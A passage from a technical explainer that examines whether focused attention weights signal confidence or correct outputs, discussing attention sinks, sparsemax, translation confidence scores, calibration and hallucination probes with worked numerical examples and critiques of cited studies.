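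| 0.9 on the first turn, 0.025 on each other | 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Equal | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Equal | 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 on the first turn, 0.025 on each other | 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3.6 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 on the second turn, 0.025 on each other | 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

The first two rows, like the earlier examples with margins of 0.2 and 3, show that concentrated attention is neither necessary nor sufficient for confidence. Similarly, when Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights in trained classifiers, the output often hardly changed, even for texts with one very large weight.

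Focused attention goes with higher confidence when a single turn has all the evidence and the attention falls on that turn. With margins of 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, moving from equal weights to 0.9 on the first turn raises the probability from 0.69 to 0.97. Putting the 0.9 on the second turn instead gives the same entropy, 0.29, but lowers the probability to 0.52.

The general rule follows from comparing the total with the average margin $\bar{m}$, which is what equal weights would give:

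$$M = \bar{m} + \sum_i \left(a_i - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)\left(m_i - \bar{m}\right)$$

The sum is positive when turns with more than an equal share of the weight tend to have above-average margins. So concentration raises a label's probability when the turns differ in how strongly they favour that label and the weight goes to the ones that favour it most. Comparing concentration across conversations also requires that they have similar average margins and similar margins for their strongest turns. Otherwise, a conversation with focused attention and weak evidence can have a lower probability than one with diffuse attention and strong evidence.

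Even under these conditions, concentration tracks only the probability of the predicted label, and that label may still be wrong.

### Focus on the current turn

Attention over turns usually includes the turn being labeled, which may get most of the weight. In Bothe and colleagues' classifiers, that turn had the largest weight on average. Focused attention can therefore mean that the conversation history got hardly any weight.

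Suppose the classifier in the invented example gave an attention weight of 0.9 to "Yeah" and 0.025 to each of the other turns. The total would be 0.9 × (−1) + 0.025 × 8 = −0.7, and the classifier would predict "backchannel" with a probability of 0.67. The normalised entropy would fall from 0.68 to 0.29, but the classifier would have given a weight of only 0.025 to the question that makes "Yeah" an answer.

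Many turns can be labeled correctly without the history. "Uh-huh", for example, is nearly always a backchannel. Focus on the current turn could therefore correlate with correct labels simply because such focus is common when the wording is clear. The correlation would then be evidence about the wording and would not show that the classifier had found a decisive earlier turn.

A researcher can separate the two cases by reporting the weight on the current turn, then rescaling the earlier turns' weights to sum to one and measuring their entropy. In the original example, the earlier turns have rescaled weights of 0.625, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.125, with a normalised entropy of 0.77. If "Yeah" has a weight of 0.9, the four earlier turns have equal weights and a normalised entropy of 1, so the list that looked more focused is spread evenly over the history. If a recurrent network has already mixed the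 turns, though, the current turn's hidden state may contain the question, so the classifier may have used the question even when "Yeah" has a weight of 0.9.

### Conversation length and the scale of the scores

A conversation with one turn has a weight of 1 on that turn and an entropy of 0, whatever the turn contains. With two turns, the largest weight cannot be below 0.5. The largest weight and the raw entropy therefore partly measure the length of the conversation. If opening turns are easier to classify, for example because many are greetings, low entropy will predict correct labels even if the weights contain no information about evidence.

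Normalising the entropy removes only part of this effect. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if all the scores stay within a fixed range, every weight shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of items, $n$, grows. Suppose one relevant turn has a score of 3.58 and all others have 0. With four other turns, the relevant one gets a weight of 0.90 and the normalised entropy is 0.29. With 19 others, its weight is 0.65 and the normalised entropy is 0.55, although its score is still 3.58.

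Multiplying all the scores by the same factor keeps the turns in the same order but changes how concentrated the weights are. Doubling the scores in the invented example produces weights of 0.84 for "Yeah", 0.15 for the question and about 0.006 for each older turn. The normalised entropy drops from 0.68 to 0.32. The total also drops, from 1.4 to 0.33, because the extra weight goes to a turn that counts against the label. The probability of "yes-answer" falls from 0.80 to 0.58, so the classifier becomes less confident even though its attention is more focused.

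*Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023) shows that the lowest possible attention entropy falls roughly exponentially as the scale of the attention scores grows. In its experiments, very low entropy accompanied unstable training, in which the training error swung widely or grew without limit. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes how a larger variance in the scores can make the softmax put almost all the weight on a single token. Two classifiers with different score scales can therefore have different typical entropies, and an entropy threshold chosen for one may not suit the other.

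### Attention sinks

Many transformer language models put a large share of their attention on the first token of the input, normally a marker for the start of the text, even when it has no relevant meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues on a model with 15 billion parameters. The first token received 46.7 per cent of the attention on average across all layers, and 83 per cent in one layer.

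Most explanations start from the fact that attention weights must sum to one. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) uses "attention underload" for cases when no token is relevant and the model leaves the weight on the first token, where it has little effect on the rest of the computation. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that this is useful because it keeps a model from mixing information between tokens too much.

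*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require an attention sink. The proof uses a task in which each sequence contains a start marker, ordinary tokens with random content and one trigger token. At the trigger, the model has to output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start marker. It has to output zero everywhere else.

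Any one-layer softmax model that performs this task almost perfectly must put nearly all its weight on the start marker at every position except the trigger. If it put substantial weight on ordinary tokens at those positions, it could output zero only by shrinking their vectors to almost nothing, and it could not then compute their average at the trigger. In a deeper model, at least one layer must form a sink at some position. Attention that replaces negative scores with zero and does not require the weights to sum to one can perform the task without any sink.

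In this task, the model's attention is almost completely focused when it has nothing to report and spreads over the earlier tokens when it is collecting information. This is the opposite of how concentration is usually interpreted. Ran-Milo points to heads in trained language models that behave similarly. One head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker, and one in Llama 2 7B is active on computer code but attends to the first token in ordinary text.

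In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how sinks form in Llama and Qwen models. In the early layers, the first token's vector gets extremely large values in a few entries. A later normalisation step makes such vectors nearly identical across texts, which lets many heads learn to give them high scores. In seven models, more than 98 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary developed these large values when placed first, so the values depend far more on a token's position than on which token it is.

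They also trained language models with different designs. Two models that differed only in their feed-forward layers predicted text equally well, but scored 69.3 per cent and 46.0 per cent on the measure of how common sinks were. Adding a gate that scales each head's output according to the current hidden state removed the sinks with little loss of performance. How focused a transformer's attention looks can therefore depend heavily on design choices that have little effect on how well it predicts.

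Researchers disagree about whether sinks carry any information. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) describes them as a store for surplus attention that may add nothing to the output. It found no sinks in models of up to a billion parameters that used sigmoid attention, where the weights need not sum to one. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites newer work arguing that the sink contains information about the whole input and affects what the model generates. On either view, a large weight on the first token is poor evidence that the wording of the opening turn mattered.

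An analyst who adds up a transformer's weights over each turn therefore has to decide whether to include the sink. Counting it as part of the opening turn makes that turn look important in almost every conversation, while dropping it and rescaling the other weights can exaggerate small differences. For example, if a head assigns 0.90 to the start marker, 0.06 to one turn and 0.01 to each of four others, rescaling raises the turn weights to 0.60 and 0.10 each, although the five turns together received only 0.10 of the original attention.

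Giving the model a separate place to put surplus attention weight does not always keep that weight off the first token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a learned sink that does not correspond to any token. The sink absorbed much of the surplus in some heads, but in others the first token still received substantial attention. The final design does not include the learned sink.

These results concern attention heads inside transformers. A classifier with one attention step over turns has far fewer places where a sink can form, but its surplus weight must still go somewhere.

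### A dummy turn for missing information

*Learn to Focus* (Zhang and Wang, 2021) describes a dialogue-state tracker, a system that records what a user has asked for, such as the area of a hotel or the day of a booking. Each item is called a slot, and the tracker computes separate attention weights over the conversation turns for each slot.

Zhang and Wang wanted the highest weight to fall on the turn that contains or implies the slot's value, so they added a penalty to the training objective for weight placed elsewhere. They also put a dummy turn containing only the word "none" at the start of every dialogue, and trained the tracker to attend to it when a slot never comes up in the conversation.

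In one example, the user never mentions hotel parking, and the highest weight for the parking slot falls on the dummy turn. For the area slot, it falls on the turn that contains the value "east". If both weights were 0.9 and the rest were equal, the two lists would have the same entropy, and only the position of the highest weight would show which slot the user had mentioned. The tracker may be right in both cases, so concentrated attention could still correlate with correct outputs here. In a classifier without a dummy turn, the weight for an unmentioned slot would have to go to real turns, where a reader could mistake it for evidence.

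The experiments also show that more focus is not always better. Zhang and Wang measured how often the highest weight fell on the intended turn and how often the tracker got every slot in a dialogue state right.

| Strength of the focus penalty | Highest weight on the intended turn (%) | All slots correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.89 | 50.23 |
| 0.1 | 96.31 | 51.32 |
| 0.2 | 96.47 | 50.80 |
| 1 | 96.63 | 48.87 |

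A moderate penalty improved both figures. A stronger penalty continued to move the highest weight to the intended turn but made the tracker less accurate. Zhang and Wang suspect that focusing too much on one turn makes the tracker underuse the context, though they add that a large penalty may also interfere with learning the values themselves.

### Near-uniform weights in customer-service chats

Freeman, Merriman and colleagues (2018), in *Paying Attention to Attention*, studied chats between customers and the automated assistants of two airlines. A hierarchical attention network, similar to the one Serrano and Smith later tested, processed the customer's turns as they arrived and predicted whether a person should take over the chat. The researchers wanted to use the attention weights to show that person which turns had led to the handover, but in some chats attention was diffuse, with almost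 equal weights across turns, so highlighting turns did not help.

Freeman and colleagues measured uniformity as the number of turns minus the perplexity of the attention weights, so equal weights score 0. At a threshold of 0.5, about 20 per cent of the 1,268 chats that required a handover counted as near-uniform. They considered this threshold too loose because it included weights such as 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. They chose 0.18 instead, which left 138 chats, or 10.9 per cent.

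The classifier correctly identified 85 of these 138 chats (62 per cent) as needing a handover. In a separate evaluation over five random splits of the data, it identified 75.9 per cent of all the chats that needed one. The classifier may have been less accurate when its attention was diffuse, as Galassi and colleagues would predict. Freeman and colleagues do not make this comparison. They excluded the misclassified chats because they wanted to test a new way of highlighting turns on correctly classified chats only.

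The comparison is weak. The two percentages come from different samples of chats, and both samples include only chats that needed a handover, so they do not show whether diffuse attention also occurred with false alarms. The measure of uniformity depends strongly on chat length. With two turns, weights of 0.70 and 0.30 count as near-uniform at the 0.18 threshold, whereas a chat with ten turns needs a perplexity of at least 9.82. A single turn is uniform by definition, and at one of the airlines the median chat had only one customer turn. The 138 chats probably include a high share of short ones, which may be harder to classify because they give the classifier less information. Comparing chats of equal length would show whether the weights add any information beyond length.

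Freeman and colleagues also found that a new turn changed the weights from near-uniform to uneven 1,589 times, and 710 of these changes coincided with a handover. Only 22 of the 259 changes in the opposite direction did. Chat length affects this result too. The first turn of a chat always has uniform weights, so a change to uneven weights is likely as soon as the customer sends a second message.

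### Making attention sparse

If focused attention were easier to interpret, a developer might try to force it with sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can give turns a weight of exactly zero. Sparsemax subtracts the same number from every score and replaces negative results with zero, using the number that makes the weights sum to one. For the scores in the invented example, it gives a weight of 0.94 to "Yeah", 0.06 to the question and zero to the older turns. The total becomes −0.44 and the label changes to "backchannel", though a classifier trained with sparsemax would learn different scores.

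Meister and colleagues tested whether sparse attention identifies a small set of influential words. They trained recurrent networks and small transformers to classify film reviews and newsgroup posts, then compared the attention weights with the size of the gradient for both the hidden states and the input words. The table gives the average Kendall's tau between the two.

| Network and dataset | Hidden states, softmax → sparsemax | Words, softmax → sparsemax |
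|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, IMDB | 0.77 → 0.98 | 0.36 → 0.31 |
| Recurrent, newsgroups | 0.78 → 0.98 | 0.24 → 0.25 |
| Recurrent, SST | 0.80 → 0.97 | 0.25 → 0.45 |
| Transformer, IMDB | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.67 → 0.44 |
| Transformer, newsgroups | 0.62 → 0.76 | 0.54 → 0.47 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.89 → 0.88 | 0.72 → 0.67 |

Sparse attention usually agreed better with the importance of the hidden states. Part of this gain is automatic, since a small change to a hidden state with zero weight generally has no effect on the output. Agreement with the importance of the words fell in four of the six comparisons and rose clearly in only one.

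The likely reason is that each hidden state contained information from many words. Meister and colleagues measured how evenly the words influenced each hidden state and found normalised entropies between 0.46 and 0.93, with little difference between softmax and sparsemax. Attention that selected only a few hidden states therefore still drew on many words. The same would apply to a conversation classifier that runs a recurrent network over the turns before a sparse attention step.

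Meister and colleagues found no reason to believe that sparse attention makes a model easier to interpret, though they cite Treviso and Martins (2020), who found that sparsity made attention more useful as an explanation. Later work on transformers is somewhat more favourable. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), further training with a penalty on attention connections concentrated the computation for a task in fewer heads and connections without harming the model's original performance. The paper still warns against treating the resulting circuits as complete explanations.

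### Entropy can point either way

*DeCoDrift* (Tabib, Bayzid and Rahman, 2026) says of attention maps over images that "Entropy has no universally correct direction." Concentrated attention can mean that a model has found the right object or that it has fixed on the wrong one, and diffuse attention can mean that the model is uncertain or that it is using context properly.

They used a model that outlines objects in images, applied it to electron microscope slices of rat brain, and fed each outline back to the model as a guide for the next. When they anchored the process to the true outlines, slices with more diffuse attention (higher entropy) had better outlines, with a correlation of 0.967 across only eight slices. When the model relied on its own earlier outlines, as it would in normal use, neither entropy nor any of their other measures correlated significantly with outline quality across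 the slices.

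## Whether focused attention goes with correct answers

Focused attention could go with high predicted probability, correct answers or good calibration, and none of these implies the others. Suppose a classifier labels 200 turns, 100 with focused attention and 100 with diffuse attention. On the focused turns, its average confidence is 0.90 and it labels 80 correctly. On the diffuse turns, its average confidence is 0.70 and it labels 70 correctly. Focused attention then goes with higher confidence and more correct labels, but confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.10 on the focused turns and matches it on the diffuse ones.

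Much of the older evidence comes from machine translation. A translation system with attention computes a separate list of weights over the source sentence for each word it produces, so each translation has a table of weights.

### A confidence score for translations

In *Confidence through Attention*, Rikters and Fishel (2017) proposed a score that rates a translation using only its attention weights. They used recurrent systems with a single attention step. They expected strong links between one or two words on each side in a good translation, and weak, scattered links in a bad one.

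The score adds up three terms. One measures coverage:

$$\text{CDP} = -\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \ln\Big(1 + \big(1 - \sum_i \alpha_{ji}\big)^2\Big)$$

Here $J$ is the number of source tokens, and $\alpha_{ji}$ is the weight on source token $j$ when the system produces output token $i$. A source token whose weights add up to 1 over the whole translation contributes 0. A token that received little attention, with a total of 0.2, contributes −0.49 before averaging. One with a total of 2.5, because it had high weights for several output tokens, contributes −1.18.

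The other two terms measure dispersion. For each output token, the score subtracts the entropy of its weights over the source. It does the same in the other direction, after rescaling the weights on each source token to sum to one over the output. (The printed formulas have the opposite sign, but the reported values are negative, so more dispersion must lower the score.)

A sentence about traffic accidents in Latvia was mistranslated as one about the European Year of Intercultural Dialogue, and the translation scored −5.85. A good translation of a sentence about a man with a big heart scored −2.02. The average attention entropy over output tokens was 2.81 for the bad translation and 1.08 for the good one. If the logarithms are natural, these values correspond to attention spread evenly over about 17 and 3 tokens, respectively.

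A larger test did not support the intuition, although these two examples fit it. Native Latvian speakers rated two systems' translations of 200 sentences in each direction between English and Latvian. For English to Latvian, Kendall's tau between the score and the ratings was 0.086, so the two agreed on 54 per cent of the pairs the readers rated differently. For Latvian to English, tau was −0.153 and agreement was 42 per cent. The entropy over output tokens did worst there, with a tau of −0.200, so readers preferred the translation with the more diffuse attention in 60 per cent of these pairs.

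Rikters and Fishel call the correlation weak in the abstract and good in the conclusion, but only "weak" fits the figures. They suspect that free translations score low because some of their words have no clear counterpart. In their example, readers gave a high rating to a low-scoring translation of a sentence about a chef found dead in a shopping mall. However, the translation leaves out both his job and the mall, so the readers may have been too generous. The two translations in each pair also come from different networks, and one network may have more concentrated attention than the other, whatever the quality of its translations.

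The researchers then used the score to filter training data and to choose between translations. For the filtering, they had a system translate about six million news sentences back into the other language to make extra training data, and kept the half with the best scores. For the selection, they had two systems translate the same sentence and chose the translation with the better score. The table gives BLEU for both uses, measured on a full test set for filtering and on 200 sentences for selection.

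| Direction | All extra data | Half chosen by a language model | Half chosen by attention | Better single system | Translation chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Latvian | 13.50 | 13.52 | 12.76 | 13.80 | 14.79 |
| Latvian to English | 13.81 | 14.30 | 14.83 | 12.64 | 12.65 |
| English to German | 22.68 | 23.48 | 23.16 | 22.35 | 20.19 |
| German to English | 29.35 | 29.42 | 29.47 | 30.53 | 27.06 |

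Filtering by attention helped in three translation directions and hurt in one. The abstract's gain of 2.22 points comes from a set of 200 sentences; on the full test set, the same comparison shows a gain of 1.02. The experiment also did not compare the half kept by attention with a randomly chosen half. In earlier work that the paper cites, doubling the amount of back-translated data made the results worse, so discarding half could help regardless of how it is chosen.

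Selecting translations by attention gained almost a point for English to Latvian, where the two systems were about equally good. For German, where one system was clearly better, it lost 2.2 and 3.5 points compared with always using that system. Rikters and Fishel explain that a badly trained system can be more confident about a bad translation than a good system is about a decent one. Across the four directions, the score's choice matched human preference in 47 to 62.5 per cent of sentences, compared with 50 per cent expected from choosing at random.

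### An untranslated sentence that scored 95 per cent

A year later, Rikters (2018), in *Debugging Neural Machine Translations*, described a case where the score failed. A system that should have translated "Kepler measures spin rates of stars in Pleiades cluster" into Latvian returned the English sentence unchanged. The translation scored 95.44% because its tokens aligned almost perfectly one-to-one with the same tokens in the input.

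Users who sorted translations by confidence kept finding untranslated sentences near the top. Rikters added a penalty for outputs that share a long stretch of text with the source, which lowered the Kepler sentence's score to 25.02 per cent. In another example, a near-copy scored 28.63 per cent with the penalty, while a weak but real translation scored 53.1 per cent.

The repair uses the words of the two sentences, not their attention weights. The weights may have accurately shown where the system got each word, even though the output was wrong. A conversation classifier could fail in the same way if it put nearly all its weight on the right question but its last layer then assigned the wrong act.

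### Diffuse attention and calibration

Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether attention entropy is related to calibration. They measured the calibration of six publicly available models, five recurrent and one Transformer. At each position, they gave the model the correct preceding words and compared its probabilities for the next word with the word that followed. Their calibration error covers the probabilities of every word in the vocabulary, not just the top choice. It ranged from 2.9 to 9.8 per cent, and all five recurrent models were overconfident.

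They suspected that attention was partly the cause. An attention step averages the hidden states, which removes any uncertainty about where to attend, so the output probabilities do not reflect it.

The same could happen with turns. Suppose a classifier gives two turns weights of 0.5 each because either could be relevant, and their margins for "yes-answer" are +6 and −2. The weighted total is 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. But if only one turn is relevant, with equal chances for each, the probability should be the average of 0.998 and 0.12, which is 0.56. With two equally weighted turns, the mixture never gives the predicted label a lower probability than this average, so any error from this source makes the classifier overconfident. If both turns contain real evidence, though, mixing them is appropriate and diffuse weights are not a problem.

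To test the idea, Kumar and Sarawagi split the recurrent models' predictions at an attention entropy of 1.0. They left out the Transformer because it was unclear how to measure attention uncertainty across several heads.

| Model | Calibration error, low entropy (%) | Calibration error, high entropy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English–Vietnamese | 9.0 | 13.0 |
| English–German, 4 layers | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| English–German, 8 layers | 4.8 | 5.4 |
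| German–English, standard design | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| German–English, GNMT design | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| The same GNMT model, only probabilities of 0.8 to 1.0 | 3.9 | 5.9 |

Diffuse attention went with worse calibration in four of the five models. In the German–English GNMT model, the relation was reversed over the whole test set and held only among high-probability predictions. The paper gives this breakdown for no other model, so it is hard to know whether high-probability predictions behave differently in general.

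These figures measure how far off the models' probabilities were, not whether the models were wrong more often when their attention was diffuse. Other differences between the two groups could also contribute to the gap. The marker that ends a sentence was especially badly calibrated. In one of the English–German models, only 60 per cent of end markers predicted with 0.90 to 0.95 confidence were correct. If attention tends to be diffuse at the end of a sentence, this marker alone could account for part of it.

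Kumar and Sarawagi then replaced the single temperature used in ordinary temperature scaling with one that varied with the attention entropy and each word's own probability. They also corrected the end marker's probability separately, based on how much of the source the model had covered. In the recurrent models, calibration error fell to between 2.0 and 3.5 per cent, compared with 2.1 to 3.8 for a single fixed temperature, and the two methods never differed by more than 0.3 points on the same model. Translation quality improved more clearly. For Vietnamese, the varying temperature raised BLEU from 26.2 to 26.6, while the fixed one lowered it to 26.0. Because the method combines several signals, the experiment doesn't show how much attention entropy contributed to either gain.

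### Attention entropy beside the output probabilities

*Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) compares attention entropy, as a measure of translation quality, with the probabilities that a translation system produces anyway. It covers six language pairs, ranging from English–German, which has plenty of training data, to Nepali–English, which has little. People rated translations of Wikipedia sentences from 1 to 100, and the researchers looked for measures that tracked these ratings without being trained on them.

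Their simplest measure from the output was the average log-probability of the translated words. They also used the entropy of the distribution over the vocabulary, and the average log-probability over repeated runs with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Their attention measure was the entropy of each output word's attention weights over the source, averaged across the output words.

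Fomicheva and colleagues used Transformers, so every head in every layer gave a different value. They did not know in advance which would be best, so they tried the minimum and the average. The minimum may always come from a head that attends to one fixed position, and the average can obscure a useful head because it includes many that have no relation to quality.

The measures that rivalled trained quality estimators were based on probabilities, not attention. The dropout measure's correlation with the ratings ranged from 0.26 for English–German to 0.69 for Romanian–English. Fomicheva and colleagues also observe that, in earlier work on recurrent systems, attention-based measures were competitive only when a trained estimator combined them with other features.

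Yankovskaya and Fishel, in *Low-Resource Translation Quality Estimation for Estonian*, used the 2017 coverage and dispersion terms to judge translations from systems they had no access to. They forced a second system to produce each translation word by word and recorded its attention. These weights describe how the second system processes the sentence pair. They may help to judge quality, but they are not evidence of the confidence of the system that produced the translation.

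*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) directly compares the entropy of the attention weights with the entropy of the next-token probabilities in language models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning. It finds the two "related but non-equivalent". The researchers also split the tokens by each entropy and trained on the parts separately, and the two ways of splitting led to different behaviour. In these models, focused attention therefore cannot stand in for a high predicted probability.

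*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) charts attention entropy for a few selected tasks in three types of transformer. The paper cautions readers of the charts that lower entropy does not imply better performance, but it does not present this as a test result.

### True and false answers in language models

The clearest recent figures on correctness come from *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026). Aiersilan studied three open language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and compressed them to four bits per weight so they would run on a small graphics card. Four datasets each supplied up to 400 items, half true and half false. The model processed a prompt together with an answer from the dataset, and Aiersilan tested whether one could distinguish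 true answers from false ones using the model's internal state.

Aiersilan took the attention weights from the last token of the answer, computed their entropy for each head and averaged over heads. High entropy counted as a sign of a false answer. For comparison, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the hidden state of that token) predicted whether the answer was true. The table gives the range of AUROC over the three models, using the best of three layers for attention and the best of all layers for the probe.

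| Dataset | Attention entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval-QA (questions with a passage of evidence) | 0.866–0.941 | 0.997–0.998 |
| TruthfulQA (questions with tempting false answers) | 0.489–0.603 | 0.904–0.915 |
| FEVER (claims to check against Wikipedia) | 0.580–0.686 | 0.921–0.960 |
| Simple facts, such as capitals | 0.639–0.774 | 0.998–1.000 |

On HaluEval-QA, attention entropy separated true from false answers well in all three models. On the other datasets, its performance ranged from chance level to moderately useful. Aiersilan explains that when a passage supports the answer, attention concentrates on the relevant tokens. The other datasets do not include such a passage, so attention has nothing comparable to concentrate on.

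The signal on HaluEval-QA was strongest in the first layer, where the network has not yet combined information from different tokens, so attention can match words and positions but can barely match meanings. The entropy may therefore reflect whether the end of the answer repeats a word from the passage, which is a useful hint but a much simpler one than whether the passage supports the answer. Length may also matter, because Aiersilan used raw entropy and did not break down the main results by answer length.

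The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled examples from the same dataset, while attention entropy is a single number that requires no training. Even so, the gap on TruthfulQA was at least 0.3 for every model, which suggests that the hidden states contained a lot of information about truth that the averaged attention weights did not.

The answers came from the datasets, so these figures do not measure how often the models' own answers were right. This design also affects the ranking of methods. Two methods that sample new answers from the model and check whether those answers agree with each other scored near chance, which Aiersilan attributes to their never using the supplied answer.

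*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) describes a method for answers that the model generates itself. It measures how spread out each head's attention is by the Rényi entropy, $-\ln \sum_i a_i^2$, which gives large weights more influence than the Shannon entropy does. It then either averages the values over heads or uses them all in a logistic regression to predict whether the answer is correct. The regression can give each head a positive or negative coefficient, so it can treat either focused or diffuse attention in that head as a sign of a correct answer.

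### Scattered attention on brain scans, strong attention on wrong answers

Findings from two studies seem to conflict on how attention behaves when an image model is wrong. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, Sharma (2026) writes that when a classifier of brain scans made a mistake, its attention tended to scatter across the image or move off the tumour. In *When Looking Is Not Enough*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026) report false answers from models whose attention to the image was strong.

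Sharma trained two networks, a Vision Transformer and the convolutional network ResNet-50, to classify scans as showing one of three types of tumour or no tumour. Their accuracy on 1,112 test images was about 96 per cent. The claim about scattered attention is based on looking at heat maps. The published figure shows eight of these maps, all from confident, correct predictions, so readers cannot see the scattered attention claimed for errors. According to its caption, the maps were not used for any quantitative claim.

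Only half of the maps use attention weights. For ResNet-50, which has no attention step, Sharma used Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method. The claim also combines spread-out weights with weights that fall outside the tumour, though the latter can still be concentrated and so have low entropy. Each trained network made roughly 40 errors on the test set, enough to compare the entropy of the maps between right and wrong predictions, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

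Sharma averaged the class probabilities over 20 runs with dropout and ranked the scans by the entropy of the average. Setting aside the most uncertain 5 per cent raised accuracy on the rest to 98 per cent, which means that this group contained about half of the errors. The result supports deferring doubtful scans to a radiologist, and it is good evidence for using the entropy of the predicted probabilities as a confidence signal, but not the entropy of attention.

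Cao and colleagues studied models that answer questions about images. Their main example is a picture of a cricketer and the question "Is the cricket bat under the batter's body?" The correct answer is no, but LLaVA-1.5 answered yes. Attention on the image was highest in the layer that produced the false answer. The researchers call this a confident hallucination, although the probability of "yes" was only 0.58.

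That is one selected case, but they also give figures for a set of questions the model got wrong. They worked out which answer each layer would have given if it had been the final layer. The layer with the most attention on the image favoured the correct answer in 7.7 per cent of cases. This supports their argument that false answers do not always come from too little attention to the image. The set contains only wrong answers, so it cannot show whether the model attends less to the image when it is right.

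The amount of attention on the image also doesn't determine how concentrated it is. A total weight of 0.6 can fall on one small patch or spread evenly over hundreds. Cao and colleagues measured one aspect of this distribution, an "energy" that is high when the weights change abruptly from one patch to the next. The layer with the lowest energy favoured the correct answer in 43 per cent of the same cases.

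Energy and entropy can differ because entropy ignores position. In a row of five patches, the adjacent weights in 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 give an energy of 1.0, while the separated weights in 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 give 1.87. The entropy is 0.69 in both cases. Low energy therefore means that the weights form a smooth region, which may be narrow or broad.

In one further experiment, the researchers did use entropy, as one of several ways to select a layer of the model. Their method corrects the model's output by subtracting part of what the selected layer would have predicted. They scored the corrected image descriptions by how often these mentioned objects that were not in the picture, averaging two error rates. The uncorrected model scored 32.7. Selecting the layer by the amount of attention on the image lowered this to 30.4, by entropy to 28.8, and by energy, as in the full method, to 26.2. Attention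 entropy was therefore useful for selecting a layer, but the experiment did not test whether it could tell right answers from wrong ones.

Sharma describes where attention fell on the image, and Cao and colleagues measure how much attention the image received, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Neither compares how concentrated attention was for correct and incorrect answers.

### From words and images to turns

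Diffuse attention goes with poorer calibration in most of the recurrent translation models tested, and with false answers in language models that have a passage to check their answers against. The evidence that it indicates translation quality is weak, and the correlation changes sign with the direction of translation. The recurrent translation models are the most similar of these systems to a classifier with one attention step over conversation turns, because they also compute one list of attention weights per prediction and pass the weighted mixture to a softmax.

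Even so, much of the translation score has no equivalent for a single label. The classifier has only one output, so each turn's total weight equals its attention weight, and the totals cannot all be close to 1. With five turns, the coverage term is −0.49 for equal weights and −0.55 when one turn has all the weight, so it is slightly higher for diffuse attention. The dispersion of each turn over the outputs is always zero. That leaves only the entropy over the turns, which had the most negative correlation of the terms for Latvian to English.

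Attention entropy is also noisier for a dialogue act label than for a translation. The label has only one entropy, while a 25-word translation has 25 to average, which evens out some of the random variation between words.

The weights also depend on different things. A translation system recomputes its scores for each word, based partly on what it has produced so far, and a source word often has an obvious counterpart in the output. In the classifier of Bothe and colleagues, each turn's score depends only on its own hidden state, and an act need not correspond to one turn. An apology may be clear from its own wording, while a complaint may build up over several turns, so diffuse attention can be normal for some acts and unusual for others. If the acts with diffuse attention are also harder to classify, entropy will correlate with errors across the whole test set even if it doesn't distinguish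 right from wrong labels within any single act.

The HaluEval-QA result has a parallel in conversation, because the question before "Yeah" is evidence for the label, as the passage is for an answer. But the language models processed a candidate answer together with the passage, and the entropy came from the answer's last token. A turn classifier computes its weights before it has any label to compare with the history. To reproduce the test, a developer would have to add each candidate act to the input as text, one at a time, and measure how attention from the act spreads over the conversation.

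## Whether attention adds to the model's own probability

Even if attention tends to be more focused when the label is correct, it may not help a developer, because the classifier already outputs a probability. Ambiguous turns may get both a low probability and diffuse attention. Attention entropy would then predict errors, but the developer could catch the same errors from the probability alone.

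An attention signal is therefore worth having only if it separates right from wrong labels among predictions with the same confidence. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers*, write this condition as

$$P(T = 1 \mid c, R) \neq P(T = 1 \mid c)$$

where $T$ is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if not, $c$ is the confidence and $R$ is the signal, such as attention entropy. The right side is the share of correct labels among all predictions with confidence $c$. The left side is the share among those that also have the same value of $R$. If the two sides are always equal, attention adds no information about correctness.

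### Two hundred invented predictions

Suppose a classifier labels 200 turns, half with a confidence of 0.9 and half with 0.6, and is perfectly calibrated.

| Confidence | Attention | Turns | Correct labels | Share correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Focused | 80 | 72 | 90 |
| 0.9 | Diffuse | 20 | 18 | 90 |
| 0.6 | Focused | 20 | 12 | 60 |
| 0.6 | Diffuse | 80 | 48 | 60 |

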